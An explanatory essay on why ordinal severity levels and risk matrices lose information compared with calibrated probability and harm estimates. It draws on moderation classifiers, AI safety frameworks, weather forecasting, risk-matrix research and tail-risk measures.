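# Severity Levels and Calibrated Harm Estimates in AI Safety Decisions

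## What are severity levels and harm estimates, and what does a decision need from them?

People who run AI systems often have to decide whether something is dangerous enough to justify blocking a message, delaying a model's release or adding safeguards to the model. For many of these decisions, they use a severity level, one of a few ordered categories such as low, medium and high. They could instead use a harm estimate, which gives numbers for how likely a harm is and how large it would be.

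The choice comes up in at least three settings. The first is moderation classifiers, which are models that check text or images for harmful content. Microsoft's, for example, sorts content into safe, low, medium and high severity, and each customer chooses the level at which flagging begins. The second is the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two such thresholds, High and Critical, though the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The third is evaluations, which test what a model can do or what it will produce, and whose results researchers grade. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to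 Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model graded responses on a four-step scale from negligible to high harm.

### What kind of scale is a severity level?

Whether you can do arithmetic with a severity level depends on its type of scale. Stevens (1946) gave the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*.

Severity levels are on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. If someone dips a hand into three bowls of water and ranks them as cool, warm and hot, the ranking doesn't show how much hotter hot is than warm. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50). A ratio scale, such as temperature above absolute zero, has a true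 zero, so one value can be twice another. Probabilities, deaths and dollars are all on ratio scales.

Stevens's test for a statistic is whether it survives every relabelling that the scale allows. Suppose a team codes low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3. Model A has two low findings and one high, for an average of 1.67. Model B has three mediums and averages 2, so B looks worse. If the team codes high as 10 instead, the order of the levels stays the same, but A now averages 4 and B still averages 2. The median does not move: it is low for A and medium for B under either coding. Multiplication runs into the same trouble. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" will happily do so once the words have numbers attached. (Risk matrices are tables that turn a likelihood category and a severity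 category into one overall risk level.)

Not everyone accepts such strict rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who rely on Stevens's types ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. *On Measurement Scales* places some scales between ordinal and interval. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, and he attributed the error to how unequal the steps are. His view is probably the most useful one. An average does little damage if high is about as far above medium as medium is above low, but it can mislead badly if high covers harms a hundred times larger than those in medium.

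### Four quantities that one label can mix

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot how to break into a company's network. A reviewer who marks the request "medium" could have any of four things in mind:

- the probability that the judgement is right, for example a 90% chance that the request really does break the rules;
- the probability that harm follows, which may be far lower, since most people who ask never attack anyone;
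- the size of the harm if it does follow;
- confidence in the evidence, which is strong if the figures come from thousands of past cases and weak if they come from one person's guess.

Existing labels differ in how they treat likelihood and severity. The Gemini API, which gives developers access to Google's models, blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on its severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, although the second is arguably more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity. The scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* merges likelihood and severity into one label. In its published summary, a response is negligible if the worst-case harm is low *or* the likelihood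 is extremely low, and high if the worst-case harm is high *or* a moderate or severe harm is very likely. A catastrophic but extremely unlikely outcome therefore fits both definitions.

Confidence that a model has reached a severity level can change as the evidence improves, even when the level under discussion stays the same. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, after more evaluations, the company believed that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

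Other fields have rules for keeping likelihood and confidence separate. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told climate scientists to express likelihood as a probability and confidence in words that reflect the evidence and how far experts agree. Readers should not take the confidence words as probabilities. For US intelligence agencies, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015) forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

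Both documents also define probability words as number ranges, but the ranges differ. The climate panel uses "likely" for 66–100%, while the intelligence agencies use it for 55–80%. An event with a 60% chance is therefore "likely" on the agencies' scale but "about as likely as not" on the panel's.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its harm, added up over all the outcomes. The harms all have to be in the same unit, whether that is dollars, deaths or something more abstract.

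Suppose releasing a model has a 90% chance of causing no harm, a 9% chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0 + 9 + 100 = 109 units, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the least likely outcome. This is why Mastrandrea and colleagues urged climate scientists to report the tails of a distribution (its rare, extreme outcomes) as well as its middle.

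### Calibration, and telling cases apart

An expected-harm figure is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often events happen, so about one in ten events given a 10% probability should occur. The table below shows invented results for a classifier that estimated the probability that each of 650 messages would lead to harm.

| Forecast probability | Messages | Messages that led to harm | Observed frequency |
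|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 60% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The 20% forecasts are calibrated, while the 2% and 60% forecasts are too low. Checking calibration requires a group of cases, because a single harmful message does not prove a 2% forecast wrong.

The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* by Brier (1950), a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. For each forecast, the differences between the probability of each possible result and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not) are squared and added. The score is the average of these sums over all the forecasts. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. When there are two possible results, many later authors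 count only one, which halves every score.

In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19, where lower scores are better. If the forecaster had given a 0.3 chance of rain every time, the score would have been 0.42, the average of 0.98 for each wet occasion and 0.18 for each dry one. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 expects a score of 0.42 by reporting it, but 0.60 by rounding it down to zero.

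The constant forecast of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, since it rained three times in ten, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella because it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, points out that a forecast system can also discriminate well when its probabilities are wrong. For example, the classifier in the table gives inaccurate probabilities, but harm becomes much more frequent as they rise.

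The Brier score reflects both faults. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) splits it into calibration loss and refinement loss, the part that would remain if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The split is useful because poor calibration is often easier to fix. If harms forecast at 2% have occurred 8% of the time, a developer can correct the forecast to 8%, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. But if a model gives every case the same probability, correcting that number won't help distinguish one case from another.

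### When to act

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) presents the basic rule for acting on a calibrated probability, written for users of weather forecasts. A precaution costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Without it, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is p × L, where p is the event's probability. Taking the precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p × L exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L.

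Suppose a harmful message does 1,000 units of damage and blocking a message does 50, including the annoyance to users who meant no harm. The decision threshold is then 50/1,000, or 0.05. If a message has a 3% chance of being harmful, the expected loss from allowing it is 30, so blocking does more damage than it prevents. At 8%, the expected loss is 80, so blocking is worthwhile. This threshold is correct only if blocking prevents the whole loss. If it prevented half, the threshold would double to 0.10. The rule also requires a numerical estimate of the loss, L, which Palmer and Richardson openly assume is possible, even for losses that include human suffering.

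With these losses, the errors in the table above matter most near the threshold, where they can change the decision. A system that acts on the 2% forecasts lets all 500 of those messages through and loses 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 units, whereas blocking them all would have lost 25,000. The 60% forecasts are off by more percentage points, but that error causes no loss because blocking is the right decision at both 60% and 90%.

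Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is a precaution against something that would not have happened, and a miss is a harmful event that nobody acted on. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. The Joint Working Group gives a made-up year of daily yes-or-no rain forecasts:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 hits | 38 false alarms |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives |

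These forecasts are right 83% of the time, but whether they are worth following depends on the user's costs. Suppose protection costs 50 a day and an unprotected rainy day costs 1,000. Following the forecasts costs 120 × 50 for precautions and 23 × 1,000 for misses, or 29,000 in all. Protecting every day would cost only 18,250, so this user would be better off ignoring the forecasts and always protecting. If protection cost 500 instead, the forecasts would be well worth following, because doing so would cost 83,000, compared with 182,500 for always protecting and 105,000 for never protecting.

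Palmer and Richardson found this pattern in real forecasts of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. The weather centre's single best forecast had no value to users with very low or very high ratios of C to L, who did better by relying on how often it usually rains. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of many forecasts run side by side, were valuable to a much wider range of users. The ensemble stayed ahead in the medium range even when the single forecast was converted into probabilities using its past errors, so some of its advantage came from better information and not only from the use of probabilities.

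A low threshold also means a good rule can produce many false alarms. When the probability is exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 precautions are unnecessary, but 20 precautions at 50 units each total 1,000 units, the same as the one loss they prevent.

This makes the Brier score harder to use as a guide to safety. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the score amounts to an average of regret, the avoidable loss from wrong decisions, taken over all thresholds between 0 and 1 with equal weight. Thresholds below 0.05 make up a twentieth of that range but may be the only ones that matter for very severe harms, so a classifier could have an excellent Brier score and still do badly at those thresholds. The paper proposes averaging only over thresholds that are plausible for the decision.

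### What levels and estimates are for

The rule p × L > C requires numbers, which a severity level alone does not provide. Levels instead give people something to agree on before a result comes in, when less is at stake. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, describes thresholds as points, fixed beforehand, above which further mitigations become necessary. OpenAI published its August notice about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, which left little time to debate the value of L. Even Krisper, who wants to abandon risk matrices, acknowledges that they are simple and seem intuitive, and that people favour them when data are scarce.

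An estimate carries more information than a severity level. Analysts can add it to other estimates and check its probabilities against outcomes, and users with different stakes can apply different thresholds to it. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants in the OECD discussions doubted that anyone could easily set such limits for frontier AI, which changes constantly, has countless uses and has a short record of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

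The participants also warned that a precise number can conceal a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. In the example above, the judgement is that one missed harm is as bad as twenty needless blocks, the ratio of 50 to 1,000. A rule to block everything at medium or above involves a similar trade-off, though nobody has to write the ratio down.

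## What information does a severity level throw away?

Suppose a moderation team labels a message "low" when its probability of causing harm is between 0 and 0.1. Suppose also that the probabilities for low messages are spread evenly across that range. As in the earlier example, a harmful message does 1,000 units of damage and blocking a message does 50, so the threshold for blocking is a probability of 0.05. Half of the low messages are above that threshold, but they carry the same label as the half below it.

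Someone who sees only the label has to treat every message labeled low alike. These messages have an average probability of harm of 0.05, so allowing them all gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units per message. Blocking them all gives the same loss, so no policy based on the label alone can do better.

Someone who knows each message's probability can allow the lower half and block the upper half. Messages in the lower half have an average probability of 0.025, so allowing one has an expected loss of 25 units. Blocking one in the upper half loses 50 units. The average loss per decision is therefore (25 + 50)/2 = 37.5 units, and relying on the label alone makes it a third higher.

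### Why the borders matter more than the number of levels

The team could avoid this loss by splitting "low" into two levels at 0.05, then allowing everything in the lower level and blocking everything in the upper one. The average cost would be 37.5, the same as with the full probabilities. A small error in placing the split would raise the average cost only slightly. With a split at 0.04, the team would needlessly block the messages between 0.04 and 0.05, but the average cost would rise only to 38, because blocking those messages has only a slightly higher average cost than allowing them.

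But a border that suits one user may be useless to another. A second company that uses the same labels but loses only 20 units when it blocks a message would have a threshold of 0.02. With exact probabilities, it would allow the fifth of messages below 0.02, at an average loss of 10, and block the rest at a loss of 20, for an overall average of 18. With two levels split at 0.05, the best it can do is block everything at a loss of 20, as it would without the split.

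The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that coarsening a signal, which means merging some of its values, can never improve an ideal decision maker's choices. Anyone who knows the probability can work out the level and do whatever they would have done with the level alone. Coarsening does no harm if the best action is the same for every case within a level, as it is when the borders between levels match the decision thresholds. Blackwell also proved a converse. If one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision maker, whatever their stakes, then the second is equivalent to a coarsened or noisy version of the first.

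Blackwell's result applies to an ideal decision maker, who has accurate probabilities and uses them without effort or mistakes. Real people may have inaccurate probabilities, and using them may take effort and lead to mistakes, so the result does not show whether they decide better with numbers.

### Range compression

The harm in these examples was always 1,000 units. If the harm varies too, the border no longer sits at a single probability. When blocking itself does 50 units of harm, it is worthwhile above a probability of 50% if it prevents a harm of 100 units, 5% for 1,000 units and 0.5% for 10,000. On a graph of probability against severity, these points form a downward-sloping curve.

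A risk matrix divides the same graph into rectangles. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains that their edges are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow a sloping curve. Some cells therefore contain hazards on both sides of the curve, however carefully someone chooses the borders.

Most of the mathematical criticism of risk matrices goes back to Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which used the term "range compression" for giving identical ratings to very different risks. The problem is easiest to see in a top category with no upper limit. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) discusses an oil-industry matrix whose worst category starts at $20 million, so a loss of $20 million gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.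 Similarly, Wolters Kluwer points out that an example severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization puts an accident that kills one or two people in the same category as the loss of an aircraft with mass casualties.

Lower categories can be just as wide. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for infections that patients might catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. They estimated each risk by multiplying its frequency by a severity value. The estimates in their "low" category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

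Range compression also limits how many pairs of hazards a matrix can rank. The simplest matrix has two categories on each scale, with a border at 0.5. Hazards below 0.5 on both scales are low, those above 0.5 on both are high, and the rest are medium. A high hazard always ranks above a low one, because the product of its two values is above 0.25 and the low hazard's is below 0.25. But a medium hazard can have a product anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so it could be smaller than a low hazard or larger than a high one. If hazards are spread evenly across the matrix, the chance that a random pair consists of one low and one high is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 12.5%. The order of the other 87.5% of pairs can't be determined from their ratings alone. Cox reports that users of typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

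### Cox's three conditions

Since no matrix can reproduce the order of the underlying risks perfectly, Cox asked what a reasonable one should at least achieve. He proposed three conditions for a matrix with red cells for the highest risks, green cells for the lowest and yellow cells in between. Eight to Late sets them out as follows:

- **Weak consistency.** Every hazard in a red cell is larger than every hazard in a green cell, where size means probability times severity.
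- **Betweenness.** A hazard whose probability and severity both rise cannot jump straight from green to red. It has to pass through at least one other colour on the way.
- **Consistent colouring.** Hazards of equal size should have the same colour. A grid cannot achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green. A cell is red if its hazards are as large as those in other red cells and none is as small as a hazard in a green cell. The reverse holds for green cells, and yellow covers the cells that overlap with both.

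These requirements leave very little freedom in how to colour a matrix. First, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell covers severities from 0.67 to 1 and probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67, and the cell directly below it is green. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a probability of 0.35 is red and has a product of 0.245. One with a severity of 0.95 and a probability of 0.32 is green but has a larger product, 0.304, which breaks weak consistency.

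The bottom row and the left-hand column also cannot contain a red cell. The bottom row includes probabilities close to zero, so even its cell for the worst severity contains products close to zero, smaller than some of those in the green corner. The same reasoning applies to the left-hand column, which includes severities close to zero. From these two results and the other conditions, Cox proved that the whole bottom row and left-hand column must be green and that the next row and column cannot contain any red.

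With three colours and evenly spaced categories, a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix then has only one permissible colouring. (Krisper notes that a 5×5 matrix has two.) This is the 4×4 version:

| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
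| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In the bottom row, a hazard of the greatest possible severity is green even if its probability is 24%, which many people would find alarming. Its probability times its severity is 0.24, while a hazard with a probability and severity of 0.3 has a product of only 0.09 and is yellow. Cox's conditions guarantee only that red hazards have larger products than green ones, so a yellow hazard can have a smaller product than a green one or a larger product than a red one. If hazards are spread evenly across this matrix, 7 of the 16 cells are green and 4 are red, so the colours reliably show which hazard is larger in only 22% of pairs.

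Many real matrices cover a wide range of harms more easily by using logarithmic categories, each of which might be ten times the one before. Hazards of equal size then lie along straight diagonal lines instead of curves, but the lines still cut through the cells.

### When the order is backwards

A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Cox described a case in which probability falls as severity rises and their sum stays constant. Suppose the sum is 0.75 and the matrix is again the simplest one, with borders at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.3 then has a probability of 0.45.

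| Severity | Probability | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Both low hazards are larger than both medium ones, and the same is true of every low and medium hazard on the line. The product of severity and probability is greatest when they are equal, at 0.375 each, and shrinks as they move apart. A hazard is low when its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. The product is 0.125 at both ends of that range, so every low hazard is above 0.125 and every medium hazard is below it. No hazard is high, because severity and probability would both have to be above 0.5, and they add up to only 0.75. Anyone who used this matrix to decide which of a low and a medium hazard was larger would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin.

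Whether a risk matrix ranks hazards correctly depends on how probability and severity are related. If the two were always equal, every hazard would be rated either low or high, and the matrix would correctly order every pair of one low and one high hazard. But Vatanpour and colleagues expect probability to fall as severity rises in many situations where people use matrices, because organisations work hardest to make the most serious accidents rare.

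They chose donated blood for their study because it had this property. Among 12 infections, the rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more frequent infections were always less severe. Yet the matrix worked reasonably well, in that the infections it placed in the medium category were larger risks than those in the low category. The researchers found a reversal only after fitting a curve to the data and using it to generate four extra points. Two of these points fell in the medium category, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus in the low category had an estimated risk of 10. They had also assigned the severity values by judgement, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst, so different values could have changed the result. Their study suggests that negative correlation makes reversals possible but not common.

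Reversals can also arise from the categories in official standards. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would probably get the highest frequency rating, but the larger spill gets a higher severity rating and therefore a higher overall risk rating. The leak with the smaller spills releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

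### An audit of 30 petroleum papers

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for such flaws in matrices that engineers recommended to one another. They searched a database of petroleum-engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They removed those published before 2000, then kept the 68 that promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Dropping papers that repeated the same example left 30.

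All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's conditions. One reason was that engineers used yellow to mean a medium risk, whereas Cox intended it mainly as a buffer between red and green. In eight papers, the matrix could rate a rare catastrophe yellow even though its expected loss was higher than that of the red outcomes. In one illustration, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow and has an expected loss of $12.5 million, while the largest expected loss among the red outcomes is $11.25 million.

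Thomas and colleagues also worked through an example based on a published assessment of a drilling hazard. The hazard has three possible outcomes: severe losses of drilling fluid, problems controlling the well, and a blowout. The matrix has six categories on each scale. The industry commonly numbers the categories from 1 for the mildest to 6 for the worst and multiplies the two numbers. Some engineers number them the other way round, so the lowest score is the worst. The table shows both scores, along with the range of expected losses.

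| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $0.4–2 million |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $0.5–2 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | Over $1 million |

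Renumbering the categories moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. Neither order is reliable, but ranking the blowout last is particularly worrying, because a blowout that costs more than $40 million has an expected loss above $2 million, more than either of the other outcomes can reach. According to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of the audit, lower scores were worse in five of the 30 papers and higher scores were worse in the rest.

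The choice of category ranges also affects the scores. The original drilling assessment had overlapping ranges of $1–5 million and $2–20 million, so a loss of $3 million could have gone in either. Even without an overlap, moving a border slightly can change the ranking. The blowout's 5% probability is at the top of a category that runs from 1% to 5%. If the company had drawn that border at 4%, the blowout would have moved up a category and scored 3 × 6 = 18, overtaking the well-control problems. The auditors systematically varied the width of the categories and found that small adjustments could produce large changes in the order of priorities. No well-established rules exist for choosing the widths, and many practitioners use whatever ranges are in their company's documents.

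The auditors also proposed measuring how much each matrix distorted the true distances between risks, but the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that none of the 30 papers contained enough numbers to do this.

An audit of this kind can reveal design flaws in matrices but not how much worse the resulting decisions were. Engineers who saw "blowout" at the bottom of a list might well have ignored the list. The authors looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions and were not aware of any. They conceded in a footnote that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss risks is helpful. Even so, they concluded that the flaws were inherent in the structure of matrices and recommended replacing them.

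### The case for keeping matrices

Cox made a milder recommendation, that matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices entirely, provided organisations treat the results as one input to a decision and don't decide by the colour of a cell alone.

Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who has also helped build software for making risk matrices, defends them more warmly. In *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), he argues that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. In one of his examples, a hypothetical team assesses the risk that an employee will slip on water from a leaking pipe. The team first rates a minor injury as unlikely, but raises the rating after checking the incident reports and finding more than seven cases in ten years. The reports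 supplied the evidence, but having to choose a rating gave the team a reason to check them.

Talbot replies to Cox's complaint about poor resolution that managers seldom need a complete ranking, because any risk in the top ten needs attention and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) adds that lists of 200 or more risks usually shrink to between 30 and 50 once someone combines the duplicates. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to sort a long list, but it is weaker when the matrix has to identify the most serious risk, since a blowout ranked at the bottom of the list might never reach the top ten.

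Another disagreement is over whether people avoid the ends of a scale. Talbot cites the decision analyst Douglas Hubbard, who found that 75% of the scores in a set of information-technology projects were either 3 or 4. A five-point scale carries much less information if people use only two of its points. Talbot argues that most risks do belong in the middle, because organisations don't record trivial risks and those with frequent catastrophes don't survive for long. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from the scores alone.

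Talbot also objects to the drilling example. He says a blowout has so many possible causes and consequences that no tool could rate it sensibly without a more precise description. He has a point about the description, since the cost of a blowout can vary so widely. But greater precision could make the matrix's ratings worse. Suppose the engineers split the 5% risk of a blowout into five causes, each with a probability of 1%. Each would score 1 × 6 = 6, half the original score, although the total risk would be the same. The engineers could see this by adding the probabilities, but they have no rule for adding the levels.

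### What numerical ranges repair

The most promising reform is to assign each category a numerical range. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year at one site, and a severity between 1 and 10 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death.

Numerical ranges remove much of the ambiguity in verbal definitions, because two people who agree on a probability have to choose the same category. Krisper describes a car-safety standard that defines one level of exposure as a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and the next as once a month or more for an average driver. It is hard to say where a situation that arises six times a year belongs, or how large the majority has to be. Talbot believes that independent teams will usually reach similar ratings if the definitions are good enough,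 but he gives no measurements.

Talbot says that multiplying category numbers sets a matrix up to fail, and he adds them in his own example. Addition ranks the drilling outcomes in the same order whether higher numbers mean more risk or less. It can also be correct if every step on both scales multiplies the probability or loss by the same factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The drilling matrix does not meet that condition, because most steps on the probability scale double the probability, while most steps on the loss scale multiply the loss by four or five.

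Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, take the idea further for weather warnings by choosing the probability borders according to how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, the border should be at 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. This is the earlier cost-loss rule in another form, and it puts the borders where, by Blackwell's result, they don't make decisions worse.

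Their example is a fictitious town on a river. When the river rises above 3 metres, it floods a causeway. Residents consider a miss as bad as a false alarm at this level, so forecasters issue a yellow warning at a probability of 50%. Above 4 metres, the primary school has to close. A miss is then three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for an orange warning is 25%. Above 6 metres, the water isolates a third of the town. A miss is then four times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for a red warning is 20%. Forecasters compare the probability of exceeding each height with the threshold for that height and issue the highest warning that applies. They never multiply a likelihood by a severity, so it doesn't matter how the categories are numbered.

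The severity categories in this scheme overlap on purpose, so "moderate or worse" includes everything severe or extreme. Suppose instead that the categories were separate and a warning required at least a 10% probability in one of them. A forecast of 9% for moderate, 9% for severe and 9% for extreme would produce no warning, but a forecast of 11% for moderate and zero for the others would. The first forecast is more threatening, because it gives a 27% chance of harm that is at least moderate. With overlapping categories, forecasters would count that 27% and issue a warning.

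With numerical borders, an agency can also check its warnings against what happened. For the 20% threshold, Taggart and Wilke give a false alarm a penalty of 0.2, a miss a penalty of 0.8, and a correct forecast no penalty. As with the Brier score, honest forecasts then get the best expected score. The agency can also give more weight to the most important warnings. In the flood example, the weights for the yellow, orange and red thresholds are 1, 3 and 10.

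Several of the original flaws remain. In the Ministry of Defence example, the largest risk in a single cell is 100 times the smallest, because each side of the cell covers a tenfold range. A top category without an upper limit groups a $20 million loss with a $50 billion one. A tiny change in an estimate can move a hazard across a boundary, and boundaries chosen for one town's costs may be wrong for the next town downstream.

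Categories also discard uncertainty. If engineers think the probability of a blowout is between 4% and 30%, their estimate covers four categories of the drilling matrix, but they can mark only one. Krisper observes that a precise estimate also becomes as vague as the category that contains it.

Reversals also persist in any matrix that sorts probability and severity separately before combining them. Multiplying the two first and assigning a level afterwards prevents them. If "medium" means an expected loss of $1–10 million and "high" means anything above that, a medium risk cannot have a larger expected loss than a high one. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a similar approach to drinking-water safety in Alberta, where numerical ratings for frequency and consequence determine each risk's place in the matrix. They think this approach probably avoids worse-than-random results, as long as the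 ratings are valid.

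## What does an expected-harm figure hide, and can it be checked?

Multiplying probability by severity before assigning a level stops a matrix from ranking risks backwards, but the product hides how bad the worst outcome could be. A 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths and a 1-in-100-million chance of a billion deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, and in both cases the most likely result is that nobody dies. But the first risk is at worst a serious accident, while the second could kill about one in eight people alive.

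A decision maker could reasonably treat these two risks differently. Societies recover from accidents that kill 100 people, but the loss of a billion could do permanent damage that a death count leaves out. Some people are also risk-averse, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value insufficient for anyone who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Others have a hard limit on what they can lose. An insurer can't pay a claim larger than its capital, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that insurers must hold much more capital when losses are more variable, even if the expected loss is the same.

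An analyst can build some of this aversion into the harm scale. If the harm of N deaths counts as N to the power of 1.2, the first risk has an expected harm of 25 and the second 631. But the choice of exponent is a value judgement. With an exponent of 1 the two risks tie, and with a lower one the first is worse.

### Curves instead of averages

Other industries show the difference with a curve. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued for defining risk as "probability and consequence" rather than probability times consequence. They proposed plotting, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. When the damage is deaths, engineers call this an FN curve.

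*Risk Curve*, part of TU Delft's online textbook, describes a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The other kills 100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year.

| Deaths | Yearly probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.1% |
| 11 to 100 | 0.1% |
| More than 100 | 0% |

The expected number of deaths per year is the area under the curve, which is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2. Different curves can have the same area, so a reader given only the expected number cannot recover the curve.

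Curves also help people compare projects. Engineers who designed a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay had to convince a regulator that it was safe enough, so they plotted its risk beside the risks of existing engineering works around the world. But two curves can cross, in which case neither design is simply the riskier one. A curve also doesn't show how much worse a single large accident is than many small ones. *COMAH Safety Reports*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says judgements about chemical sites should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". However, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reductions when the potential for many deaths at once is the only concern.

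Financial firms often use shorter summaries of the tail, and *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies two of them to AI losses. Value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that has a 99% chance of not being exceeded. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Of the two risks at the start of this section, the first has a value at risk of 100 deaths and the second has a value at risk of zero, because a 1-in-100-million event lies far beyond the 99% mark. Expected shortfall is 100 deaths for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the two measures rank the risks in opposite orders.

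Both measures require a believable distribution of losses. Where none exists, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends describing the loss in a severe but plausible scenario and listing the assumptions, without assigning a probability.

### When the average depends on the tail

Harms are often skewed, with many small incidents and a few enormous ones. A common model for such harms is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. Suppose half of all incidents of some kind cost less than $1 million and half cost more. The table shows two distributions with that median. About two-thirds of incidents fall within a factor of 7 of the median in the narrower distribution, and within a factor of 20 in the wider one.

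| | Narrower (σ = 2) | Wider (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mean cost | $7.4 million | $90 million |
| Incidents that cost more than the mean | 16% | 7% |
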